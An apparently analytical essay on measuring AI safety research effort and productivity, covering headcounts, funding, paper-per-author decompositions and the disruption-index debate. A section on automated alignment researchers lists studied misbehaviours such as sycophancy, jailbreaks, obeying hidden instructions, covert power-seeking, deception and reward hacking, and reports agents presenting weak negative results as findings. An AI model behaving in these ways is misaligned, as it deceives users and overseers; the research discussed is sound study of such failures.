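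80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a careers guide, reports much faster growth, from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It puts the growth at 3,000%, which works out at about 54% a year. The 2025 figure may not be independent of McAleese's, but the 2017 figure is far below the 110 technical FTEs alone that his list implies for that year.

At 21% annual growth, at least 32% of the field's members arrived within the last two years, compared with at least 58% at 54% growth. Anyone who blames inexperience for a fall in quality would need to know which growth rate is closer to the truth.

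Most objections to the 2025 count concern people it leaves out. An academic at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that many organisations do safety work without calling it that, and suggested the count was really of people at AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed. The academic also said that his centre had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. ETO's data support the point about Chinese groups, at least under its broad definition. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third worldwide for safety articles, but neither appears by name on McAleese's technical list.

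The list's counts of company staff are also weak. Readers were surprised by how few researchers it includes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese explained that he had tried to count teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), which leaves out people who do such work occasionally. Together with OpenAI (15) and Meta (5), the two companies have 90 technical FTEs on his list. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests more loosely that the people who focus on safety at the generative AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people at most.

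The count also includes some people it shouldn't. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on risks from very advanced AI. But the count probably misses more people than it wrongly includes. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between his two posts, as he discovered people who had already been in the field, and inferred that the current number could be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs instead of about 600. That correction may be too big, because part of the upward revision came from the constant-size assumption.

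An earlier set of estimates suggests that academics account for much of the uncertainty. In December 2022, one analyst used three methods to estimate the number of technical FTEs working on existential risk from AI. A database of organisations gave 196, and an adjusted version of McAleese's first list gave 267. The third method, which added a share of academic computer science, gave 580, with a 90% range from 125 to 1,848.

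No comparable count for 2026 seems to be public. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number of people working on misalignment is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands, and says the organisation commissioned newer estimates that remain unpublished. With thousands of fellows graduating in one year, the total seems likely to exceed McAleese's. In productivity research, however, a consistent undercount matters less than one that varies from year to year, because a list that includes half the field every year still gives the correct growth rate.

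### Counting money

Spending is in principle a better measure of effort than headcount, since it includes computing, equipment and support staff. But no public total seems to cover philanthropies, governments and companies under one definition of AI safety, and the available figures are rough. A former grantmaker estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably provides more than half of the philanthropic money, so its published grants would give a minimum for total spending.

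Staff numbers offer a crude check on funding estimates. If each of McAleese's 1,100 FTEs costs $150,000 to $500,000 a year, which is only an assumption, the total would be $165 million to $550 million before any large computing bills. Adding this range to the philanthropic figure would count some money twice, because grants pay many of the same salaries. Adding every funder's grants to every organisation's budget would cause the same problem. Spreading a three-year grant over three years also avoids showing a misleading jump in funding in the year of the award and a drop the year after.

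Government spending on research is hard to separate from spending on other work. McAleese lists 75 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but these bodies also write standards, enforce rules or advise ministers. Counting their whole budgets would exaggerate the research effort, while counting only the salaries of people who publish would leave out the confidential tests these bodies run on companies' models.

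Company spending is the hardest to attribute because the same work can make a model both safer and more profitable. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count training language models to follow instructions with human feedback among their examples of influential safety research, but that method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. If it counts as safety research, then a large part of the cost of finishing any commercial model counts as safety spending.

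Computing costs make spending on safety harder to measure. Safety teams use the same chips as everyone else in a company, and their share can be valued at what the company paid for the chips or at what customers would have paid to use them. Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate either figure. They also have a reason to define safety broadly when they speak to regulators and the public.

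An analyst can still set lower and upper limits on a company's safety spending. The lower limit covers work the company would drop if it cared only about sales, and the upper limit covers everything that plausibly makes its models safer. If a company spends $50 million on a dedicated safety team and its computing, and $200 million on training that makes a model both obedient and less likely to cause harm, its safety spending is between $50 million and $250 million. An analyst should track growth in each limit separately, because a company could seem to multiply its safety budget by five just by switching from the first definition to the second.

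### AI systems that do research

Until recently, people did all of a field's labour. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do some of it. Two studies from 2026 show why it is hard to say how much.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, built what they call automated alignment researchers. Each was an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They tested the agents on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models:

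- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- answering harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs
- seeking power by covert or harmful means
- deception
- making claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training a small model to behave better, wrote the method up and, once a monitoring program had approved its code, trained the model for about half an hour. It then posted the result where the other four could build on it. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests, by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

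share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

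The top method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and didn't just teach them to do well on the tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was far from equal, because the humans couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues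 don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and accept that researchers at leading companies might have done better. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of scored attempts.

Another comparison by Chen and colleagues is more informative about who is needed. They started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well, so an experienced person's opening suggestion added nothing measurable on problems with good benchmarks. But people had still chosen the problems, picked and checked the benchmarks and written the rules, and the agents in both sets had read the same human research.

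Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that no benchmark could settle. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. An agent, again running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

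They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them early and presented weak negative results as findings. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

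Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different company's model and software and saw much the same failures, so a quirk of one system is a less likely explanation. The rejections are evidence about mid-2026 agents and may soon be outdated. The team plans further tests with newer models.

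The studies are fairly consistent. Agents were productive where a computer could score each attempt within the hour, but poor at deciding what was worth attempting. AI safety involves both kinds of work, and the second is also riskier to automate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research depends on judgments that are hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Those errors could lead developers to trust an unsafe system. An analyst could also mistakenly count this flawed work as useful labour.

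### Why headcount understates effort

Now that AI agents do useful research, headcount understates the labour going into a field, so dividing progress by headcount overstates the field's research productivity. Suppose a team has ten researchers in each of two years. In the second year, its AI agents do work that would have taken five more people, and the team makes 50% more progress. Progress per researcher rises by 50%, although progress per unit of labour hasn't changed.

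Adding agents to the headcount would be worse. Kirgis and colleagues' agents each had 144 hours, about three and a half working weeks, and produced papers that experts rejected. Chen and colleagues' agents often repeated one another. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, so a thousand attempts produced fewer than a thousand independent ideas.

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chips that trained the small models, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Measured by cost, an hour of an agent's work therefore counts for about a thirty-seventh of a person's hour, but the two are equal when measured by time, and the agent's hour might be worth more when measured by results on these particular benchmarks. Prices also change, so a lab could use twice as much automated labour and spend less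 on it.

The most meaningful unit is probably the human time that agents save, which is the time a competent person would have needed to produce the work the team used, minus the time people spent preparing and checking it. If agents wrote and ran experiments that would have taken a researcher 100 hours, and a colleague spent 30 hours setting them up and finding mistakes, the agents contributed 70 hours. If the colleague had spent 120 hours, the team would have lost 20 hours. These estimates are subjective, and people may be bad at guessing how long unfamiliar work would take. Asking them about a random sample of tasks soon after completion would limit the error.

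Few organisations are likely to have such records for past years. The practical course is to report people, spending on computing and agents' contribution as separate series, with well-specified tasks separated from open-ended ones. Readers can then check whether a change in productivity holds under different assumptions about the value of an agent's work.

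## Separating more researchers from more work per researcher

A field can publish more papers because more people write them or because each person writes more. An analyst can separate the two exactly only by knowing both the number of papers and the number of people who wrote them, and both numbers must cover the same people. In AI safety they usually don't, which can make researchers look far more productive than they are.

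### An exact split

Fractional counting makes the separation possible, because the credit that authors receive for a year's papers adds up to the number of papers. Therefore

papers = active authors × mean fractional output

Active authors are the people who published at least one paper in the field that year, and mean fractional output is their average credit. The equation is true by arithmetic in every field and year.

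Suppose 100 authors write 50 papers in one year, and some years later 400 authors write 240. The number of authors has grown fourfold, mean fractional output has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 (a factor of 1.2), and papers have grown 4.8-fold. Because the two factors multiply, it isn't obvious how much of the growth belongs to each. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(growth in papers) = log(growth in authors) + log(growth in mean fractional output)

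In natural logarithms, this is 1.57 = 1.39 + 0.18, so the increase in authors accounts for 88% of the growth in papers and the increase in output per author for 12%. One share can exceed 100% when the other is negative. If the 400 authors had written only 150 papers, the increase in authors would account for 126% of the growth and the fall in output per author for −26%.

Mean fractional output has two parts of its own:

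mean fractional output = papers per author ÷ authors per paper

Here "papers per author" is a whole count, which gives every coauthor credit for a full paper. A fractional count divides the credit for each paper among its coauthors. If average team size grows faster than papers per author, the whole count can rise every year while the fractional count falls.

The split counts only active authors, so it misses researchers who publish nothing in a given year. Imagine a field of 1,000 researchers in which 500 publish one solo paper each. If better tools let 750 of them publish one each, papers rise by half, and the whole increase counts as growth in authors, although nobody has joined the field. The split also doesn't identify causes. If a founder spends a year helping five newcomers with their first papers, those papers count as growth in authors, even if the newcomers couldn't have written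 them alone.

### Computer science from 2010 to 2025

In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied this split to computer science. They mainly used 852,481 computer science papers from 2010 to 2025 on the preprint server arXiv. They also used DBLP, a bibliography of formally published work, and submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

Growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in computer science preprints between 2022 and 2025, and growth in output per author accounted for the other 1.1%. When Li and colleagues credited each paper only to its first author, the shares were 91.1% and 8.9%.

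Over a longer period, output per author rose or fell depending on the count:

| Measure | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per author per year (whole count) | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53.1% |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80.0% |
| Mean fractional output | 0.58 | 0.50 | −14.9% |

A hiring committee that compares publication lists would conclude that computer scientists had become 50% more productive, while someone who divides the number of papers by the number of authors would find them 15% less productive. Neither figure measures how much work people did, because one author's share of a five-author paper may take more or less time than half of a two-author paper.

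The same pattern appeared well before language models. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) covers papers from conferences and workshops sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery between 1990 and 2012. The number of papers grew by 9.3% a year and the number of authors by 10.6%, which implies that fractional output per author fell by about 1.2% a year. The number of people whose publications spanned at least five years grew as fast as the total number of authors, so students who published once and left don't explain the growth.

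Preprint counts overstate the community's growth. Between 2010 and 2023, the yearly number of computer science papers grew 12.3-fold on arXiv but only twofold in DBLP. Over the same period, the share of formally publishing authors who also had a preprint rose by 25 percentage points. Some authors who were new to arXiv were therefore already in the field and had only started posting their papers there. The main result still holds, because the number of authors grew faster than the number of papers in DBLP too. At ICLR, submissions grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, and the number of people submitting grew 25.0-fold.

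### Why the average hardly moved

A flat average can hide large changes among the people behind it. Li and colleagues divided the authors of computer science preprints in 2021 and 2025 into four groups:

| Group | Authors | Mean fractional output, 2021 | Mean fractional output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | none |
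| First appeared after 2021 | 203,928 | none | 0.328 |
| Returned after missing 2021 | 36,574 | none | 0.493 |

Authors who published in both years raised their output by 41.3%. But the average across all authors fell by 1%, because newcomers made up two-thirds of authors in 2025 and each produced about a third as much as a continuing author. The lower average fits the dilution claim, even though established authors produced more. Newcomers produced almost as much as the people who had left (0.328 papers each, compared with 0.342), so they lowered the average mainly because there were so many of them.

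The 41.3% rise does not measure how much a typical researcher sped up. The group includes only people who were still publishing four years later, and many of them will have gone from being students to supervising students. The same comparison for 2017 to 2021 would show how much of the rise comes from ordinary career progress.

Li and colleagues partly address this by grouping authors according to their output in 2018–2020. Average first-author output rose in every group between 2021 and 2025, but unevenly. Among continuing authors in the top 5%, the mean rose by about a third while the median stayed at two papers a year. Across all authors, the variance of fractional output rose by 60.8%, and inequality grew more than in any other four-year period since 2010. The most prolific authors' share of papers is therefore less fixed than the long record from Poland suggests, at least in a discipline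 growing this fast.

Low output is also weak evidence of newcomers' ability. Roughly three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, many of them in computer science. Among all authors credited with less than a quarter of a paper in 2025, 90.3% had a single paper with at least five authors, so they rank low mainly because they worked in a large team.

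Whether newcomers stay may matter more to a young field than how much they publish at first. Li and colleagues followed people whose first computer science publication appeared between 2010 and 2022. Of those who wrote it with an established computer scientist, 70.7% published in the discipline again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those whose coauthors were all newcomers too. The gap persisted in the third year, when the figures were 41.4% and 27.7%.

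Mentoring may keep people in a field, but newcomers who work with established researchers could also keep publishing for other reasons. Established researchers choose whom to work with, and a newcomer in their laboratory probably also has a salary and several years of funding. An established coauthor may also add a former student's name to later papers that the student would not have started alone.

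### How papers scale with newcomers

Bettencourt and colleagues described growth in their six young fields with a different equation. They compared the number of papers each year with the number of authors who were new to the field that year, and found that

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

where C is a constant. The scaling exponent α is separate from the exponent for links between coauthors in the same fields. If α is 1, doubling the yearly number of newcomers doubles the number of papers. In general, doubling the newcomers multiplies the papers by 2^α:

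| Field | α | Papers when newcomers double |
|---|---|---|
| Prions | 0.78 | 1.72 times |
| H5N1 bird flu | 0.87 | 1.83 times |
| Quantum computing, early years | 1.00 | 2.00 times |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | 2.19 times |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | 2.43 times |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | 2.50 times |
| Quantum computing, later years | 1.37 | 2.58 times |

With an exponent of 0.78, each doubling lowers the number of papers per newcomer by 14%. With 1.37, each doubling raises it by 29%.

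The exponent for quantum computing changed, which Bettencourt and colleagues link to the breakthroughs of 1994–95. The value of 1.37 applies only to years with about 1,000 new authors or more. They had expected theoretical physics to have the highest exponents, since a theorist needs little equipment. They suggest that quantum computing and nanotubes had higher exponents because of intense funding and media attention. If so, a high exponent may reflect how much money each researcher has rather than how many opportunities the subject offers.

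To explain where the newcomers came from, Bettencourt and colleagues adapted a model of epidemics. It divides people into four groups: those who might take up a topic, those who have encountered it but not yet published on it, those who publish on it and can pass it on, and those who have stopped. People move from the first group to the second through contact with those publishing on the topic, while recruitment adds new people to the first group. The average number of people that one author would "infect" in a fully receptive population is β/γ, where β is the rate of effective contact and γ is the rate at which authors stop publishing. This number ranged from about 2 for prions to 64 for inflation. These values are much higher than those for most diseases because a researcher can pass on an idea for years.

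The model closely fits the growth in authors in all six fields, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has up to nine adjustable parameters and the curves are smooth. For quantum computing, Bettencourt and colleagues also had to assume that recruitment began in 1990. The model does not predict how many papers people write, so a good fit is not evidence that α measures productivity.

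### What else moves the exponent

A more basic reason to doubt that idea is that the equation counts everyone's papers but only new authors. Suppose a field recruits 100 people in its first year, 150 in its second and 200 in its third. Nobody leaves, and each person writes half a paper a year. The field publishes 50 papers in the first year and 225 in the third, because by then it has 450 authors. The annual number of newcomers has doubled and the annual number of papers has grown 4.5-fold, which gives an exponent of 2.17, although no one's output has changed.

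Staying longer in a field can therefore raise the exponent as much as working harder. This may help explain the high exponent for carbon nanotubes, since the fitted model implies that authors kept publishing on them for about ten years. But the same model implies that quantum computing authors spent less than a year on the topic, and the exponent for that field is even higher.

Growing teams have the opposite effect. If 100 newcomers work in pairs and each appears on one paper, they produce 50 papers. If 400 newcomers later work in groups of four, and each again appears on one paper, they produce 100. The number of newcomers has quadrupled but the number of papers has only doubled, so the exponent is 0.5, even though each newcomer has as many papers as before. Bettencourt and colleagues did not adjust for team size, so their low exponents for prions and bird flu could reflect larger biomedical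 teams instead of a shortage of good problems.

In *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2017) show how team size affects the relationship between a subfield's size and its papers per author. They compared hundreds of subfields of different sizes within physics, mathematics and economics, counting all authors rather than only new ones. The exponents relating papers to authors were 1.036, 1.074 and 1.010 respectively, so larger subfields had slightly more papers per author. A few subfields with huge experimental teams lowered the physics exponent. Papers on storage rings and colliders, for example, averaged almost 18 authors. Excluding papers with more than ten authors raised the physics exponent to 1.091.

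Dong and colleagues then counted each person once for every paper they wrote, as a simple tally of names would. All the exponents fell below 1, to 0.877 in physics, 0.962 in mathematics and 0.947 in economics. The same papers thus show either rising or falling returns to size, depending on how one counts their authors. Comparisons between large and small subfields also can't establish what happens to one subfield as it grows, because a large subfield may have become large by offering plenty of publishable problems.

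Errors in matching names to people can produce exponents this far from 1. Dong and colleagues treated authors with the same surname and initials as one person. They checked a sample from one physics topic by hand and found that this method wrongly merged different people in 9% of cases and wrongly split one person into several in about 4%.

A constant error rate wouldn't affect the exponent, but errors from merging namesakes probably become more common as a field grows, because more authors share a name. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 authors to 10,000 and its papers also grow tenfold, so the true exponent is 1. If merging lowers the author count by 2% at the start and 10% at the end, an analyst will count 980 authors and then 9,000. The estimated exponent will be 1.038, close to the one Dong and colleagues found for physics.

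Splitting has a different effect on a count of newcomers, because an established author who adds a middle initial is counted as a new one. As a field ages and more of its papers come from established authors, these false newcomers accumulate and lower the exponent.

Errors in matching names to people are less likely to overturn the results for computer science. Li and colleagues found that cleaning and matching names changed the number of authors in 2025 by only 1.4%. That check mostly catches variants of one person's name, so different people with the same name may still be counted as one. But if shared names have become more common, the number of authors grew faster than estimated, which would strengthen the conclusion.

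### Language models and longer publication lists

Output per author can also rise because writing gets easier. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. To flag abstracts written with language models, they trained a detector on the words in human-written abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of them. They treated the month of an author's first flagged abstract as the date of adoption, and compared the author's output before and after it with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

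Output rose among researchers who adopted language models, by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). The gains were largest for people with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43.0% to 89.3%, as one would expect if the models mainly make it easier to write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim that language models caused the increase, since people choose whether and when to use them.

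Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, identified a further problem with the way the study dates adoption. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of n papers in a month is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 20%, the chance of at least one flagged paper is 20% in a month with one paper and 67% in a month with five, so the month of supposed adoption tends to be a busy one. The month before it contains no flagged paper by definition, so it tends to be quiet. In the simplest version of their model, output in that month averages 1 − p times its normal level, or 80%. When the author returns to normal afterwards, output seems to have risen by 25%, even though the author's normal level has not changed.

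Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose habits never changed. When they dated each author's AI adoption by the first paper flagged by a detector, 99.8% of tests showed a statistically significant increase in output, compared with 4.9% when the dates were random. They then rebuilt the original analysis with real arXiv papers and found an average increase equivalent to about 43%. When they replaced the detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find", the increase was about 45%. Using the detector on a period before ChatGPT existed still showed an increase of about 12%.

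Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the distortion is real but argue that it explains only part of the increase. The size of the distortion depends on how often the detector flags a paper, and some of the substitutes flagged papers more often than the real detector did. When Kusumegi and colleagues compared the detector with random flags at the same rate, the increase measured with the detector was still larger by 13% to 20%, depending on how strict they made the detector.

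They also tried designs that avoid the problem. In one, they identified adopters from papers in 2023 and compared those adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17.3% or 25.1%, again depending on strictness, while the same method found no increase in data from before ChatGPT. That comparison has no control group, so the increase includes the effects of anything else that changed between 2022 and 2024. Another design gave an increase of about 7%, which should be too low because its control group included people who adopted language models later.

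An estimate of 7% to 25% is more believable than the original 36% for arXiv, but it is still only an association. It also may not apply to AI safety, because Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core subfields of AI. Their data also end in mid-2024, before today's much more capable models were available.

Newcomers could have masked an effect of this size in computer science, so the nearly constant average there is not evidence against it. The effect also makes growth curves harder to interpret. Suppose a field's authors and its yearly newcomers both quadruple while better writing tools raise everyone's output by 20%. Papers grow 4.8-fold and the scaling exponent is 1.13, the same as for cosmic strings, even though the field's size did not affect anyone's output. To separate the effect of field size from that of better tools, an analyst would need to compare fields that grew at different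 speeds over the same years.

The extra papers also don't necessarily contain more research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers without signs of language-model use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, while among papers with such signs, they were less likely to be.

### AI safety papers and AI safety staff

A public tracker of three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, shows how fast AI safety papers have multiplied. A language model used the titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that the conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, and it classed 2,328 as AI safety. It put fairness, general reliability and explanations of narrow models in separate categories. The yearly number of AI safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count reached 999 before that year's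 NeurIPS.

The other count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. One language model picked out possible safety papers, and another kept those in which safety was a main goal.

| Year | Tracker, three conferences (share of accepted papers) | Silva, ten conferences (share of accepted papers) |
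|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |

The totals differ mainly because Silva covers more conferences, but the shares are close. In both counts, the number of papers grew about 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2024. But the counts could share the same mistakes, because they use almost the same categories and models from the same company, DeepSeek. Silva's check with another company's model is more reassuring. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading, though on only 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper.

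The definition of safety matters more than the choice of model. Roytburg and Miller classed 1,882 of the papers in Silva's collection as safety, but Silva's first stage put only 27% of them in the safety class, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Calculating papers per researcher requires using the same definition to count both.

They also have to use the same people, and here the obvious calculation goes wrong. Dividing the tracker's papers by McAleese's estimates of technical FTEs gives

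- 48 ÷ 300 = 0.16 papers per FTE in 2022
- 744 ÷ 600 = 1.24 papers per FTE in 2025

The apparent rise in AI safety researchers' productivity, almost eightfold in three years, rests on a mismatch, because McAleese counted staff at AI safety organisations and most of the papers come from elsewhere. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the tracker could check had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019.

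Because the linked share fell, even the growth in papers per FTE is wrong. A better calculation would divide only the linked papers by the staff. If the share fell in a straight line from 56% in 2019 to 16% in 2026, it was about 38% in 2022 and 21% in 2025. That leaves

- 18 ÷ 300 = 0.06 linked papers per FTE in 2022
- 159 ÷ 600 = 0.27 linked papers per FTE in 2025

The gain shrinks to a little over fourfold. This estimate is rough because the starting share rests on nine papers. Even a fourfold gain is probably too high. A link can be a grant to university researchers who are on no staff list, and a linked paper counts in full even if only one of its six authors works at a safety organisation. If staff did all the work on linked papers in 2022 but only half of it in 2025, the gain falls to about twofold. Some staff who used to publish on online forums may also now submit the same kind of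 work to conferences, which the tracker would count as new output.

Calculating a matched figure would mean taking the staff lists for each year, finding those people's papers at the same conferences, and giving them only their fractional share of the credit. The alternative is to count distinct authors on the safety papers instead of staff, which is the count the identity requires. That would measure the output of everyone who publishes on AI safety, including people who do so only once.

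Data from ICLR, one of the tracker's three conferences, give some idea of what such a count would find. The number of people submitting papers there grew slightly faster than the number of submissions. If safety authors followed the same pattern, most of the fifteenfold growth in safety papers between 2022 and 2025 came from more authors, and fractional output per author hardly changed. Larger conferences also contributed, since the three together accepted 2.5 times as many papers.

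Few of those authors can have been beginners, because safety papers nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, while training takes at least 1.4 years in the model of Bettencourt and colleagues. The increase is much easier to explain if experienced machine-learning researchers turned to safety, or began to describe their existing work as safety research.

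## Measuring whether new papers displace older ones

Counts of papers and authors show how much a field publishes, but not how far its newer work departs from earlier work. The best-known evidence of this comes from citations. If a paper changes how people think about a subject, later researchers may cite it and stop citing the work it built on, whereas they will probably cite both if it only adds a detail.

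The CD (consolidation–disruption) index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, measures how much new papers displace older ones. Funk and two colleagues later used it to argue that science and technology have become much less disruptive since 1945, but critics think that missing data produced most of the decline. If the decline is real, it would support the dilution claim, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period.

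### Calculating the CD index

To score a paper, an analyst sorts later papers into three groups:

- F papers cite the scored paper but none of its sources
- B papers cite both the scored paper and at least one of its sources
- R papers cite at least one of its sources but not the scored paper

The score is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Analysts often count only later papers published within five years of the scored paper. The score is 1 if all of these papers cite the scored paper without its sources, and −1 if they all cite the scored paper together with its sources.

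Suppose the groups contain 4, 3 and 3 papers. The score is (4 − 3) / (4 + 3 + 3), or 0.1. If one of the four F papers had also cited one of the sources, the score would have been (3 − 4) / 10, or −0.1. Scores based on few citations are therefore very noisy, and most papers in a small field have few citations.

The R papers appear only in the denominator, so they pull every score towards zero. If 13 papers instead of 3 cite only the sources, the score in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.05, even though citations to the scored paper have not changed. A paper whose sources are often cited therefore scores closer to zero than a similar paper whose sources are rarely cited.

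When a database lists no references for a paper, no later papers can be counted as citing those references, so B and R are both zero and the formula becomes F / F. The paper then scores exactly 1 if it has at least one citation, regardless of its content. If it has no citations, the score is undefined.

### The reported decline

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. According to a summary in *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), the average disruption score for papers fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to close to zero. The average score for patents, measured from 1980, also fell steeply.

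Park and his coauthors also looked for the decline in the text of papers and patents. They found that titles used a less varied vocabulary and fewer new word pairings over time. Verbs associated with making things, such as "produce", had given way to verbs associated with improving them, such as "enhance". Missing references cannot explain these changes. But fashions in titles change too, so the changes are better evidence that there was a decline than of how large it was.

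Even if the decline is real, it concerns the average paper. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, describes an analysis of 41 million papers in which the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same throughout that period, though funders who paid for many times more researchers may be disappointed that it did not rise.

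### Papers without recorded references

The main criticism comes from Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. They noticed that the 2023 charts of the score distribution left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1, because a bug in the plotting software dropped the highest values. The calculation of the decline still included these papers and patents.

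Most of these works had scored 1 because the database listed no references for them. SciSciNet, an open database that Holst and colleagues used in place of the original, listed no references for 97% of the papers that scored 1. The patent data listed none for 78% of the patents with that score. They then looked up 100 such papers and 100 such patents at random, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

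Such errors can create a decline because they are more common in older records. Suppose that 20% of papers from 1950 and 2% of papers from 2010 score 1 by mistake, while all other papers average 0.05 in both years. The average falls from 0.24 to about 0.07, a drop of 71%, even though citation habits have not changed.

The 2023 study adjusted for the number of references with a straight line, which cannot capture a sudden jump at zero. Holst and colleagues added a separate variable for having no references. For papers, the share of variation the model explained rose from 15% to 95%. The table shows the effect on the decline.

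| | Fall in adjusted score, original model | Fall with the extra variable | Share of the fall remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in SciSciNet, 1944–2011 | 0.16 | 0.04 | about 25% |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | 0.37 | 0.16 | about 43% |

Three-quarters of the fall in papers and more than half of the fall in patents disappeared, but the preprint overstates the result for papers by describing the decline as "negated".

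Holst and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1.7 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010, the sample closest to AI safety. About 11% of these papers scored 1, and 85% of those had no recorded references. When they removed the papers that scored 1, the decline disappeared.

### The reply

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) accept that the charts were wrong but reject the conclusion. They added the critics' extra variable to a model of their original data. The adjusted score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

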